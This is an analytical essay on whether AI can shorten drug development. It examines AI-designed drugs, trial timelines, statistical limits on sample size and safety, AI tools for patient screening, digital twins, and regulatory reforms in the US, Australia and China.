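AI seems to have saved Insilico roughly three years at the start, a 1.2-fold speed-up on a 16-year project. Then 22 months passed between the first Phase II results and the first Phase III patient, a gap nearly two-thirds as long as the time saved. If rentosertib works, it will mainly be evidence that AI can pick a new target that matters in people. It would be the first such success, but one success wouldn't establish how often AI can do this.

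### What counts as AI-discovered

Another drug, zasocitinib, is closer to approval, and whether it counts as AI's first success depends on the definition. It is a pill for plaque psoriasis, a disease that causes scaly patches on the skin, and it blocks TYK2, an enzyme involved in inflammation. The Japanese company Takeda bought it for $4 billion. In June, Gardner (2026) reported in *Takeda's $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers' Sotyktu in head-to-head test* that it had beaten an approved drug with the same target.

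After 16 weeks, 36.5% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, compared with 13.9% on the older drug, deucravacitinib (sold as Sotyktu). Stein Gold, the trial's principal investigator, credits the difference to how selectively zasocitinib blocks TYK2 and how long it keeps an inflammatory signal switched off (*Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis Data*, 2026). The FDA is reviewing zasocitinib and should decide by mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

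Chemists designed zasocitinib using a method called free energy perturbation. Software uses the physics of atoms to calculate how much more or less tightly a molecule would bind to its target if chemists changed one part of it. They then make the most promising versions. Many people wouldn't call this AI, because most of the calculation doesn't involve a model that learns from data.

Other cases are just as hard to classify. Merck and Moderna's cancer treatment, which uses an algorithm to pick the tumour targets for each patient, met its goals for preventing recurrence in a Phase III trial. Primack and Rychlewski count it as a late-stage use of AI, but they describe it as a way of making decisions for individual patients rather than of developing drugs in general. Some companies use AI to find new uses for old drugs, and others use it to choose a target before chemists design the molecule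 conventionally. The totals of 117 and 173 differ partly because each publisher used its own criteria for what to count.

The first approval of an AI-discovered drug could come within months on a broad definition of the term, but will probably take until about 2030 on a strict one. What the software contributed matters more than the label. Zasocitinib is good evidence that better-designed molecules can help patients much more, even when the target is already known. Koller's analogy of keys and locks tends to understate this benefit. Zasocitinib doesn't show that software can choose new targets, because an approved drug had already proved that blocking its target, TYK2, works.

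### Better predictions need data from people

AI could help most by predicting which drugs will work in people, but, as Teslo points out, the data it needs to learn this come largely from trials. The US approves about 50 new drugs a year, and each approval takes about seven candidates in Phase II, so companies learn whether a drug helps a particular group of patients roughly 350 times a year. By comparison, a model that predicts binding can learn from more than a million molecules. Each trial also produces many measurements on each patient, but these are only useful if researchers can connect them to the outcome.

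Koller makes a similar comparison with software. A programmer finds out within seconds whether code runs, so an AI can try, fail and improve thousands of times a day. But nobody can make a brain disease progress faster to find out sooner whether a drug slows it.

Large laboratory datasets don't fill the gap as well as their size suggests, because a collection of hundreds of millions of cells may cover only a few genetic changes in a few cell types. Animals are also a poor guide to diseases such as Alzheimer's, and the diseases that have resisted treatment longest are often the ones most specific to humans.

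Researchers can learn some things about people without a trial. Some people inherit a gene that barely works, and their health shows roughly what would happen if a drug blocked that gene's protein for life. For example, the protein PCSK9 keeps cholesterol high. People whose copies of its gene barely work have low cholesterol and less heart disease, which suggested that a drug blocking the protein would help. Researchers can also study tissue from patients, or look for early measurements that predict later outcomes. Shaywitz, who once worked on such measurements at Merck, found it took a lot of work to convince even his own company to rely on one.

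A company can patent a molecule and keep most of the profit, but a better model of a disease also helps its competitors. Scannell argues that companies therefore invest too little in such models, which makes them sensible for governments and charities to fund.

The need for human data delays better prediction more than it limits how good prediction can become. Ten times as many trials would produce data about ten times as fast, if companies shared the results of their failures. But the first big improvement in predicting Phase II outcomes may have to wait for results from drugs that are only now entering trials.

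### Too many candidates

When the evidence for a target is good, as it is for PCSK9, many companies develop drugs against it. Chang's *The Anti-Scaling Law in Biology* counts at least 34 drugs against PCSK9, either approved or in trials, and more than 300 clinical programmes against CD19, a protein on certain immune cells. According to Koller's figures, about a quarter of drug-target pairs in the 2024 pipeline involved just 37 targets, each with more than 50 drugs. The pipeline had nearly doubled in a decade, while the number of new targets entering it each year had fallen sharply.

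Bruce Booth, a venture capitalist who funds young biotech companies and believes in AI's long-term value, argued in October 2026 that AI will make this worse before it makes it better. In Pearlman's summary of his argument, small teams can now design molecules that once took a large research department. But AI models learn from known targets and chemistry and predict poorly outside them, so these teams mostly produce more drugs for already popular targets. Booth counts more than 100 programmes worldwide for each of the top eight targets.

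Booth expects these candidates to compete for the same toxicology laboratories, manufacturing capacity and trial patients. If 100 programmes for the same disease each needed 300 people for Phase II, they would need 30,000 patients, few of whom could join more than one trial at a time. He thinks the industry's productivity will suffer for three to five years. He compares this with a 2001 forecast by Lehman Brothers and McKinsey that the human genome would flood companies with untested targets and raise their failure rates. Productivity did fall afterwards, though that alone doesn't show the genome was the cause.

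Formation Bio's *Uneven Frontiers* reports that the number of drug candidates roughly doubled in a decade while approvals stayed near 50 a year. The company develops drugs, so it gains if people see development as the bottleneck. Investors seem to agree that it is, since the company raised $600 million in October 2026 (Primack 2026, *Formation raises $600 million to fix AI's biotech bottleneck*).

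Crowding can still produce better drugs. Zasocitinib was developed later than the first drug for its target and is much better. Booth himself accepts that patients may benefit from the competition while investors lose money. Century of Bio's *AI Versus Eroom's Law*, written by an investor, agrees that the cost of trials is the main reason drugs have become so expensive, but still expects AI to produce more and better medicines.

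The value of a hundredth drug against the same target depends on what the earlier ones have shown. If the target is right, another drug may be safer or stronger, though each new one is less likely than the last to beat the best so far. If the target is wrong, all 100 will fail and take up trial places that other ideas could have used. Companies could try more targets, but an untested target is likely to fail unless they have a better way than today's cell and animal models to predict which targets matter in people.

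## What sets the length of a clinical trial

Companies still have to test even a well-chosen drug candidate in people. A Phase III trial and the regulator's review of the results take more than four years on average. That includes time spent on paperwork, finding patients and waiting to see what happens to them, and a better drug shortens only part of it.

### The calendar of a Phase III trial

*Protocol Design and Performance Benchmarks by Phase* (Getz, Smith and Kravet, 2022) uses dates from 187 trials that 20 drug makers and trial contractors finished before the pandemic. The first four rows below are its averages for Phase III. The last row is the FDA's median review time for new drugs in 2024, from Pink Sheet's *US FDA's Median Review Time Remains Less Than One Year*.

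| Step | What happens | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up | From the final trial plan to the first patient's first visit | 166 |
| Recruitment | From the first patient's first visit to the last patient's first visit | 508 |
| Follow-up | From the last patient's first visit to the last visit of all | 462 |
| Analysis | Checking the data (57 days) and writing the report (148 days) | 205 |
| Review | The FDA studies the application and decides | 356 |

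The rows add up to 1,697 days, or 4.6 years, not counting the time the company needs to prepare its application. Some applications also go through more than one review. On first review, the FDA approved 68% of ordinary applications and 76% of priority ones filed in the year to September 2024, according to its *Performance Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Act FY 2025*.

During set-up, the company agrees a contract with each hospital and gets ethics boards to approve the plan. Friends of Cancer Research's *Fast to Start, Slow to Scale* reports that, according to drug companies, the main delays in the US are long budget negotiations, repeated local reviews and understaffed hospitals.

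Recruitment is the longest step. In the average Phase III trial, 82 hospitals and clinics screened 878 people and enrolled 589. Each site enrolled about seven patients in 17 months, or one every ten weeks. Patients must have the right disease, meet about 30 other eligibility criteria, live near enough to a site and agree to take part.

If AI eliminated the time spent on set-up, analysis and review and made recruitment ten times faster, the trial would be 3.3 times as fast. It would still take 513 days (17 months), because the last patient to join would need as much follow-up as before.

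The earlier phases also involve a lot of paperwork. In the figures from Getz and colleagues, set-up, data checking and report writing take 1,088 days across all three phases, a third of the total time before review. IQVIA's *Global Trends in R&D 2025* (2025) puts the gaps between trials at 17 months per drug. If all those months were added to the total, paperwork and gaps together would make up about 42% of it. Marty Makary, a former head of the FDA, estimates that "dead time" fills almost half the period between Phase I and the application, according to Swissinfo's *AI's next pharma challenge*.

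Drug companies have caused some of the delay. Slides in CTTI's *The State of Clinical Trials* (2025) show that Phase III set-up time grew from 163 days in 2011–2015 to 208 in 2021–2024, while the time from the first patient's first visit to the last patient's last visit grew from 1,017 days to 1,113. The average number of tests and procedures in a large Phase III trial rose from 187 in 2015 to 301 in 2025. Getz and colleagues found that almost a quarter of Phase III procedures had no bearing on a trial's main outcomes.

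The length of a trial also depends on the disease. Phase III took 1,769 days for cancer drugs and 1,214 for others in 2014–2019, according to CenterWatch's *Oncology Trials Outpacing Rest of the Field in Complexity and Duration*. Yet whole cancer programmes took only about five months longer than other programmes, because companies ran much of Phase II and Phase III at the same time.

### How a drug's effect sets the size of its trial

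Many Phase III trials count events, such as deaths, heart attacks or fractures. The hazard is the rate at which events happen among people who haven't had one yet. The hazard ratio is the hazard in the treated group divided by the hazard in the control group, which gets a placebo or an older treatment. A hazard ratio of 0.8 means that, at any moment, the hazard is 20% lower in the treated group than in the control group.

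With only a few events, luck can easily produce a difference of that size. Statisticians work with the natural logarithm of the hazard ratio, which is zero when the drug does nothing. With two equal groups and d events in total, the typical error from luck in that logarithm is about 2/√d. Trials usually aim for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and at most a 5% chance of finding one that isn't there. To meet both standards, the true logarithm has to be 2.8 of those typical errors away from zero. Solving for d gives:

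events needed = 31.4 / (ln hazard ratio)²

The formula doesn't include the number of patients, because a trial of 100,000 people in which nobody has an event can't show whether the drug prevents events. How many years a trial takes depends on how often events happen. The table assumes that 5% of untreated patients have an event each year, and that the company enrols 300 patients a month until it has enough events. A patient-year is one patient followed for one year.

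| Cut in risk | Hazard ratio | Events needed | Patient-years | Length of trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 2,830 | 60,000 | 5.8 years |
| 20% | 0.8 | 630 | 14,000 | 2.8 years |
| 30% | 0.7 | 250 | 5,800 | 1.8 years |
| 50% | 0.5 | 65 | 1,700 | 1 year |
| 80% | 0.2 | 12 | 400 | 6 months |

(The last row is rough, because the formula gets less accurate with so few events.)

A trial of a drug that halves the risk needs about a tenth as many events as a trial of one that cuts it by 20%, but it still takes about a third as long. This is because patients join gradually, so a trial that runs a third as long collects only about a tenth as many patient-years.

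The company could also use the larger effect to run a smaller trial. It could collect 1,700 patient-years by following 600 people for almost three years. That would save money and increase throughput by leaving more patients for other trials, but the drug wouldn't reach the market any sooner.

Other trials measure an outcome after a fixed time, such as lung capacity after a year. Each group then needs roughly 16/e² patients, where e is the drug's effect in standard deviations (a measure of how much patients differ from one another). Doubling the effect cuts the number of patients to a quarter, which shortens recruitment, but the trial must still follow each patient for the full year.

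### Are trials slow because most drugs barely work?

Amodei thinks much, but not all, of the slowness of clinical trials comes from testing drugs with small benefits. He points out that the average cancer drug extends survival by only a few months and has serious side effects, so companies need huge trials to tell whether it is worth taking.

The size of a drug's effect influences how long recruitment and follow-up take, and these steps account for 970 of the 1,697 days in the average calendar. If drugs improved from a 20% cut in risk to a 50% cut, and recruitment and follow-up shrank as they do in the table, those two steps would take about 340 days. The whole calendar would fall from 4.6 years to 2.9. The remaining two years, spent on set-up, analysis and review, would stay the same however well the drug worked, unless people changed the procedures.

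So Amodei's explanation fits a bit more than half of the time an average Phase III trial takes. His estimate of one year for the whole process of testing a drug also requires much less paperwork and much shorter Phase I and Phase II trials. He does want less paperwork, and says in his interview with Patel that regulators built much of the system for drugs that barely work, and that drugs with clear benefits may not need all of it.

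Imatinib, a pill for chronic myeloid leukaemia, is a good historical test. In an early trial, blood counts returned to normal in 53 of the 54 patients who took a high enough dose. Doctors gave it to the first patient in June 1998, and the FDA approved it in May 2001. Human testing and review took just under three years instead of the usual eight to ten, but that was still about three times Amodei's figure. The process was this fast because the drug's effect was enormous and the FDA was willing to accept blood and bone-marrow tests in place of survival.

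### Harms that a short trial misses

A drug that obviously works can still be dangerous. If it harms a fraction p of patients, the chance that none of n patients is harmed is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n × p is about 3. So if none of n patients is harmed, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 3/n, which statisticians call the "rule of three".

In the average Phase III trial, about 295 of the 589 patients get the new drug. If none of them has a fatal reaction, the true rate could still be 1 in 100. To rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000, a company would have to give the drug to 30,000 people.

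Highly effective drugs make this problem worse. In the table above, the trial enrols about 10,000 people for a drug that cuts risk by 20%, but about 1,700 for one that cuts it by 80%. The regulator would have about a sixth as much evidence about the safety of the more effective drug.

How much this matters depends on the disease. A patient with a fatal cancer would accept a 1 in 1,000 risk of death from a cure, but a healthy person taking a pill to prevent a heart attack 20 years from now might not. The rule of three sets a minimum number of patients but not a minimum time, so a company can treat 30,000 people at once if it can find them. Doctors can also keep looking for rare harms after approval.

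Harms that build up slowly take time to find. In 1993, researchers at the US National Institutes of Health gave fialuridine, a drug for hepatitis B, to 15 patients. In earlier trials of up to four weeks, the drug had suppressed the virus well and the results hadn't alarmed researchers. In the 13th week, one patient's liver suddenly failed. The researchers stopped the drug at once, but seven patients developed severe liver damage and five of them died.

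Regulators therefore want patients to take a drug for roughly as long as such harms take to appear. For drugs taken for years to treat conditions that aren't life-threatening, international guidelines ask for 300 to 600 patients treated for six months and at least 100 treated for a year. The year of treatment leaves no time for anything else in Amodei's year.

A reader at Asimov Press objected to Teslo's article, arguing that nobody would insist on 15 more years of study if a drug made every patient healthy by every measure within a few months. That seems right for people who are already ill, because doctors can see them recover, and imatinib's quick approval supports it. The argument works less well for prevention, where the patients are healthy to begin with. Good early results can also mislead, as they did with fialuridine.

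### Osteoporosis

Teslo's example of osteoporosis shows the difference between how likely a drug is to work and how large its effect is. Osteoporosis drugs pass Phase III more than 80% of the time because there is a good rat model of the disease. But even a drug that is certain to prevent 20% of fractures still needs a trial that records 630 fractures to prove it.

Fractures depend on falls, age and other illnesses as well as on bone strength. Suppose that 1% of the control group break a hip each year. Showing that a drug cuts this risk by 20% would then take about 70,000 patient-years, or 14,000 people followed for five years. Real osteoporosis trials can be that large and long. A larger effect would shorten the trial: if the drug halved the risk, 14,000 people could have enough fractures in under eight months.

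In a trial of 7,180 women, romosozumab, an osteoporosis drug from Amgen and UCB, cut new spinal fractures by 73% in a year. There were 16 such fractures in the romosozumab group and 59 in the placebo group. Even with an effect that large, the trial needed thousands of women because fewer than 2% of those on placebo had a new spinal fracture that year.

Safety data then delayed romosozumab's approval. In another trial, of 4,093 women, 2.5% of those on romosozumab had a serious heart or circulation problem in the first year, compared with 1.9% of those on an older drug. A smaller trial would probably have missed the difference. The FDA rejected romosozumab in 2017 and approved it in 2019 with a warning.

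Teslo blames the cost of these trials for the lack of new osteoporosis drugs. Part of the reason may be that doctors already have cheap drugs that prevent many fractures. A new drug has to beat them or work for patients they don't help, which makes the trial larger and the likely profit smaller.

### Ageing

Teslo calls ageing the most extreme case. She expects that showing an effect on deaths or years of good health would require following large numbers of people for decades.

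Another problem is that the benefit of slowing ageing takes years to build up. An adult's risk of dying doubles about every eight years. Suppose a drug halves the speed of ageing, so that the risk doubles every 16 years instead. After five years, the treated group's death rate would be only about 20% lower than the control group's, and after ten years about 35% lower. In the first five years of a trial, such a valuable drug would therefore look like an ordinary one.

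In a trial of 10,000 people in their late sixties, about 2% of whom would die in the first year, it would take about six and a half years to prove that the drug reduces deaths. It would take about 12 years if the participants were in their early forties, when about 0.2% die each year. Amodei's forecast allows "a few tries" at each problem within a decade, but even the shorter of these trials would leave time for only one.

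Researchers can shorten a trial by counting more kinds of event. In the proposed TAME trial, 3,000 people aged 65 to 79 would take either the diabetes drug metformin or a placebo for about six years, and researchers would count several diseases of old age as well as deaths. Its organisers have spent years looking for funding. Amodei guesses that progress on ageing may depend most on finding a reliable biological marker of it, which would serve as a surrogate endpoint and let researchers see an effect sooner.

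### How the COVID-19 vaccines went so fast

Before the pandemic, vaccines and other drugs against infections took about eight years from the first human trial to approval, and Phase III vaccine trials alone took around three, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Applying Pre-Pandemic Benchmarks to Assess Future Speed Strategies*. Pfizer and BioNTech gave their vaccine to the first volunteers on 23 April 2020, and the FDA authorised it for emergency use on 11 December, less than eight months later. Moderna's took nine months. Amodei cites the nine months as evidence that testing goes much faster "when something works really well". (Full approval of the Pfizer vaccine took until August 2021, 16 months after the first dose.)

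By mid-November there had been 162 cases of COVID-19 in the placebo group and eight in the group given Pfizer's vaccine, a 95% reduction. But Pfizer had designed the trial to stop at 164 cases, assuming the vaccine would prevent only 60% of infections that cause illness. A 60% effective vaccine would probably have passed at about the same time. The effect still had to be large, since 170 cases would be far too few to show a 20% reduction.

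The infection rate mattered more. People in the placebo group were falling ill at a rate of about 7% a year, so the trial had enough cases after counting them for an average of six or seven weeks per volunteer. If the disease had been ten times rarer, a trial with the same volunteers would have had to count cases for about 15 months.

Recruitment was also unusually quick. Between 27 July and 14 November, 152 sites enrolled 43,548 people, or about 400 a day, while the average Phase III trial enrols about one a day. Nearly any adult could take part and many wanted to, which isn't true of a trial for a rare cancer.

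Most of the time saved came from overlapping the phases. Phase III began three months after the first human dose, while Phase I and Phase II trials together take about 4.6 years on average, according to Getz and colleagues. Compared with the eight-year benchmark, nearly two thirds of the saving came from the steps before and after Phase III. The companies also benefited from years of earlier research on mRNA and related coronaviruses.

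Overlapping phases and building factories early cost a lot of money that would have been wasted if the vaccines had failed. Governments took on much of that risk. In July 2020 the US agreed to pay $1.95 billion for 100 million doses of Pfizer's vaccine if it won authorisation, and it paid for much of the development of Moderna's. This spending sped up delivery more than it sped up the trials. Britain authorised the Pfizer vaccine on 2 December and gave the first dose outside a trial six days later.

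The wait for safety data determined when Pfizer applied to the FDA. Pfizer announced on 9 November that the vaccine was more than 90% effective, but the FDA wanted at least half of the volunteers to have been followed for two months after their second dose. Pfizer applied on 20 November, once it had those data. A trial of that size still couldn't detect the rarest harms. In April 2021, US officials paused Johnson & Johnson's vaccine after finding six cases of an unusual blood clot among nearly seven million people who had received it.

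Amodei argues that the mRNA vaccines should have taken about two months. That is close to the minimum for measuring whether they prevented illness. If all 43,548 volunteers in Pfizer's trial had got their first dose on the same day, they would have got the second three weeks later, and researchers would have started counting cases a week after that. At about 30 cases a week in the placebo group, reaching the 94 cases in Pfizer's first announcement would have taken another three weeks. That makes seven weeks, with no Phase I trial beforehand and almost no time to watch for side effects.

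Developers of future drugs could overlap trial phases and spend money before knowing whether a drug works, as COVID-19 vaccine developers did. AI might help them find drugs with similarly large effects. But heart attacks and hip fractures are less common than COVID-19 was in the autumn of 2020, so trials of drugs to prevent them would still need more time to record enough cases.

### Long trials and investment

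Companies already have a good financial reason to finish trials quickly. *Quantifying the Value of a Day of Delay in Drug Development* (Smith, DiMasi and Getz, 2025) estimates that each day of delay costs a company about $800,000 in sales and that a Phase III trial costs about $56,000 a day to run. At those rates, finishing a year early would be worth roughly $310 million. Phase III trials have grown longer anyway, so the financial incentive alone hasn't been enough to shorten them.

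The length of a trial also affects whether a company starts one. A patent lasts 20 years from the date of filing, and companies usually file before they test a drug in people. Each year of testing therefore leaves the company one less year to sell the drug without competition, although US law restores some of that time.

The best evidence comes from a 2015 study by the economists Eric Budish, Benjamin Roin and Heidi Williams, which Teslo describes. They found that about 92% of FDA approvals for blood cancers relied on surrogate endpoints, which allow shorter trials, compared with about half for solid tumours. Blood cancers also attracted 112% more private research investment. The economists estimated that getting a treatment to market a year sooner raises investment in it by 7 to 23%. If those gains compound, saving three years would raise it by 23 to 86%.

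Trial length may not account for the whole gap, because blood cancers differ from solid tumours in other ways. For instance, doctors can sample them with a needle, which makes them easier to study. But the estimate still suggests that companies would probably start more trials if trials were shorter.

Teslo expects that if AI produces better drugs while trials stay slow, money will go to diseases where results come quickly, such as cancer, and research on ageing will fall further behind. Cancer is an odd example, because its Phase III trials take about a year and a half longer than others, yet its share of all drugs in development rose from 15% in 2000 to 23% in 2020. Cancer drugs sell for high prices and many patients have no good alternative, so investors will sometimes accept a long trial for a large enough reward.

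## Running and regulating trials differently

On average, a Phase III trial and its review take 1,697 days, of which follow-up takes 462. Most of the rest is spent finding patients, setting up hospital sites, writing documents and waiting for someone to approve them. AI can already do some of this work, and governments could change the rules that create much of the remainder.

### Finding eligible patients

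Research staff usually find patients by reading medical records and checking each person against the trial's criteria. Many of the answers are in doctors' free-text notes, so a database search isn't enough, but a language model can read the notes. Software pulls out the passages relevant to each criterion, the model answers a question about them, such as whether the patient has symptoms of heart failure, and a person checks the patients who pass.

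The best test so far of using AI to find patients for trials comes from Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, whose researchers published it in *JAMA* in February 2025. They randomly divided 4,476 patients into two groups, according to the hospital group's *AI Screening for Heart Failure Clinical Trial Speeds Up Enrollment, Study Finds*. For one group, staff read the charts. For the other, an AI tool called RECTIFIER read the records first, and staff quickly checked the patients it had passed. Journal for Clinical Studies' *AI-Assisted Screening Tool Speeds Trial Eligibility Determination* reports that, over the same period, the AI-assisted method found 458 eligible patients (20.4% of its group) and the manual method found 284 (12.7%). Callers who didn't know which method had found each patient then phoned them, and 35 people in the AI group joined the heart failure trial, compared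 with 19 in the other.

Ozan Unlu, the lead author, said that AI could almost halve the time it takes to fill a trial. That may be right, but with only 54 recruits, the true speed-up could be anywhere from just over 1 to about 3 times. Similar shares of the eligible patients joined in both groups (7.6% and 6.7%), so the tool helped mainly by giving the callers more people to phone. It would help less in a rare disease, where staff can already read every chart. The heart failure trial was testing a better way to deliver existing treatments, which is easier to agree to than an unproven drug. Unlu and two colleagues have since acquired shares in the AI company AIwithCare.

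A larger trial found no benefit. Mazor, Farhat and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Trial Notifications Triggered by Artificial Intelligence–Detected Cancer Progression*, used AI to read the scan reports of 13,802 cancer patients. When a patient's cancer had grown and they looked likely to change treatment, the software sent their oncologist a list of trials that matched the tumour's genes. Of these patients, 2.20% joined a trial, compared with 2.03% of 6,905 patients whose doctors got no messages, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The commentary *From matching to facilitation* concludes that better matching alone is unlikely to raise enrolment much. In the heart failure trial somebody phoned the patient, whereas in this one a busy doctor got another message, and many doctors at this research hospital probably knew about the trials already.

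AI can also improve screening without making it faster. Winship Cancer Institute's *Study shows AI can help identify more patients for cancer clinical trials* describes a randomised comparison in which staff with an AI assistant judged cancer charts more accurately than staff without one (76.5% against 71.1%), but both groups took about 37 minutes per chart. TrialGPT, a tool from the US National Institutes of Health, cut screening time by 42.6% in a user study, but the review *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations* cautions that nobody has yet shown the same gain in routine work.

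These tests mostly used models from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones should read records better. Better reading wouldn't have saved the cancer trial, though, because finding the right patients wasn't enough. If AI halved recruitment time everywhere, the average timeline would be 254 days shorter, a speed-up of 1.18 times.

### Sites and documents

Seven large drugmakers and six smaller ones said at a conference in January 2026 that AI was saving them weeks of work on finding trial sites and participants and drafting documents, according to Aaj News' *Drugmakers turn to AI to speed trials, regulatory submissions* (2026). For a 14,000-person heart trial, Novartis replaced four to six weeks of site selection with a two-hour meeting, because AI had identified the hospitals likely to recruit well. Enrollment finished only 13 patients over target. GSK aims to make all its trials 15% faster with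 AI and other digital tools.

None of these companies published a comparison with similar trials run without AI. Brendan Smith, an analyst at TD Cowen, thought investors would have to wait another one to three years to measure any effect on development times.

Six weeks is about 2% of the average 1,697-day calendar. Data checking and report writing take 205 days, so speeding them up could save more time. Genmab, a Danish company, plans to automate much of that work with Anthropic's Claude. AI could also speed up drafting the trial plan, which happens before the 1,697 days begin. Swissinfo reports that drafting typically takes 6 to 12 months, and that Risklick, a Swiss company selling AI software for the task, puts the possible saving at up to 35%.

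If AI halves recruitment time and cuts the 205 days to 30, the total time falls from 4.6 years to 3.5. That's worth having, and regulators don't have to change their requirements, but it's a speed-up of only about 1.3 times.

### Forecasting each patient's untreated course

Differences between patients with the same disease can hide a drug's effect. Over two years, for example, some people with Alzheimer's decline quickly and others barely change. A digital twin is a forecast of how a patient would do on placebo. If these forecasts explain part of the variation between patients, statisticians can remove that part and detect the drug's effect with fewer patients.

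EMA's *Qualification opinion for Prognostic Covariate Adjustment (PROCOVA™)* (2022), from the European Medicines Agency, sets out the method in three steps:

1. Train a model on patients from past control groups and other studies, so that it can predict a patient's outcome on placebo from measurements taken at the start.
2. Estimate how accurate the forecasts will be in the new trial, and reduce the number of patients accordingly.
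3. Run the trial with a real, randomly chosen control group. Make a forecast for every patient in both groups, and adjust for it in the final analysis.

The saving depends on r, the correlation between forecast and outcome:

patients needed with forecasts = patients needed without them × (1 − r²)

Halving the size of a trial would require a correlation (r) of about 0.71. Correlations so far are much lower. In *Assessment of AI‐generated digital twin (DT) methodology*, Wang, Florian and colleagues (2025) applied forecasts to a finished Alzheimer's trial with 453 patients and got correlations of 0.36 and 0.305 on two scales. The formula gives reductions of 13% and 9% for these correlations, and Wang, Florian and colleagues put the likely reduction at 5 to 10%.

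Companies often quote a larger number because they cut patients only from the control group. If a trial needs 300 patients in each group and r² is 0.1, it can keep 300 on the drug and cut the placebo group to 245, which makes the placebo group 18% smaller but the whole trial only 9% smaller. *Accelerating randomized clinical trials in Alzheimer's Disease* (Yakubu, Bogert and colleagues, 2025) tested forecasts on three past Phase III trials and found that placebo groups could be 7 to 17% smaller than with ordinary adjustment for things like a patient's starting score. The reductions of around 35% that Swissinfo and others quote for digital twins are probably measured against trials with no adjustment.

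Because the trial still assigns patients at random, a poor forecast wastes effort but doesn't bias the result. This makes the method much safer than replacing the control group with simulated patients. The method saves little time, though. Unlearn, the company behind the Alzheimer's forecasts, told TechTarget that a 10% smaller Phase III trial would enrol its patients four months sooner. That implies the full-size trial would take 40 months to recruit, more than twice the average of 508 days. With average recruitment, the saving would be about seven weeks, and every patient would still need the full follow-up.

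The EMA allows a smaller trial only if enough patients remain for the trial's other purposes. In May 2026, European regulators' statisticians told an industry group that they had some doubts about using forecasts to shrink trials at all, since safety and subgroup analyses still need patients (minutes in EFSPI, 2026). The industry side replied that the usual ways to shrink a trial, such as narrowing the range of patients or picking an easier outcome, are worse.

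### Permission to start

Before a company first gives a new drug to people in the US, it files an investigational new drug application (IND) and waits 30 days, during which the FDA can object. An ethics board also reviews the trial. The 30-day wait adds less delay than preparing the application, which takes months of animal studies and work on manufacturing documents.

Australia requires less before a trial can start. Under its Clinical Trial Notification scheme, an ethics committee judges the science and the safety, and the company only notifies the national regulator, which doesn't evaluate the trial beforehand. Linear Clinical Research, an Australian trial centre, says about 98% of the country's trials use this scheme, including first-in-human ones. More novel or uncertain products are more likely to need the regulator's approval first, as Mallesons' *Navigating Australia's clinical trial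 landscape* explains. According to *Operation TrialBlazer*, a plan from the US health department (HHS), Australian trials can begin within 70 days of the final trial plan. Teslo, who wants the US to copy the scheme, says Australian sites start about twice as fast as American ones, though her source is informal interviews with industry leaders.

The added risk is that a committee may miss a danger that a national regulator would have caught. It's hard to say how often that happens, because regulators miss dangers too. In London in 2006, an antibody called TGN1412 caused organ failure in all six healthy men who took it. In the French city of Rennes in 2016, a volunteer died in a Phase I trial of a drug called BIA 10-2474. National regulators had approved both trials. Dosing the London volunteers one at a time would have protected most of them better than another layer of review.

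China has moved faster than either country. It began clearing a backlog of applications in 2015, and in 2018 it started letting trials go ahead if the regulator raised no objection within 60 working days. In September 2025 it halved that wait for some innovative drugs. Chinese hospitals can also approve some early studies themselves, especially of cell therapies. China overtook the US in its share of the world's Phase I trials in 2021, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Proposes Expedited Investigational New Drug Pilot Program* (2026). Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports, from a post by a senior FDA official, that Phase I can take up to two years in the US and about nine months in China. (That compares an American upper limit with a Chinese typical figure, so the real gap is smaller.)

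Regulators don't always accept data from faster trials abroad. In 2022 the FDA turned down sintilimab, a cancer drug tested only in China, and asked for a trial in patients more like those in the US. Some members of Congress want to stop the agency from accepting certain Chinese data, citing patient safety and human rights.

### What the FDA changed in 2026

In June 2026 the US health department announced Operation TrialBlazer, more because of competition from China and Australia than because of AI. The program aims to shorten Phase I by 6 to 12 months, according to Fierce Biotech. Its main test is the Expedited IND Pilot, in which outside research institutions help companies prepare their first human trials and review the plans before the FDA does. The FDA announced the final design in September, and BioCentury expected the first applications in 2027 (*FDA moving fast on expedited IND pilot*,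 2026).

*HHS Operation TrialBlazer* (2026), from the law firm Ropes & Gray, points out that working with an outside institution also takes time and money, which could offset the savings from a faster FDA review. The FDA has separately asked Congress for an optional fast route for some Phase I trials.

The FDA has also proposed a pilot program to test AI in early-phase trials. Its notice, *AI-Enabled Optimization of Early-Phase Clinical Trials Pilot Program; Request for Information* (2026), lists possible uses of AI, including choosing doses, spotting safety problems and helping to decide sooner whether to move from Phase I to Phase II. Most of the notice consists of questions, such as how to measure whether a trial became faster and what to compare it with. In July, Al-Faruque (2026) reported in *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials* that companies and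 academics had replied that the FDA should first make its aims clearer.

The FDA also plans to receive results as they come in from two other trials, a Phase II lymphoma trial and an early lung cancer trial, according to Mondaq's *FDA Makes Moves to Modernize Drug Development Clinical Trial Paradigm*. If regulators see the data during a trial, a company might not have to stop for months between phases while it writes a report and waits for an answer.

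Cutting a year from Phase I makes a 16-year project only 1.07 times as fast, but it matters more for learning. Teslo separates large trials, which mostly confirm that a drug works, from small early ones, which show researchers how a drug and a disease behave in people. If an early trial takes one year instead of two, researchers can run five rounds in five years rather than two rounds, and can give AI models human data sooner.

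The changes discussed so far would take a year off Phase I, remove the 17 months of gaps between trials and use AI to save 14 months in Phase III. Together they would cut human testing and review from about 10.5 years to about seven, without altering what a company has to prove. Getting much below seven years would require changing how trials gather evidence or what they measure.

### One trial for many drugs

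RECOVERY, a British trial of treatments for people in hospital with COVID-19, moved fast because its organisers kept it very simple. In March 2020, researchers at the University of Oxford took nine days to get from a draft plan to the first patient, while an average Phase III trial takes 166 days to set up. Doctors filled in a short form, a computer assigned each patient to one of several treatments or to usual care, and the researchers got most of the later information from national health records. The main question was whether the patient was alive after 28 days.

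On 16 June, 89 days after the first patient joined, the researchers announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, saved lives. Of 2,104 patients who got it, 22.9% died within 28 days, compared with 25.7% of 4,321 who got usual care. The same trial showed that hydroxychloroquine, which many doctors were already giving, didn't help.

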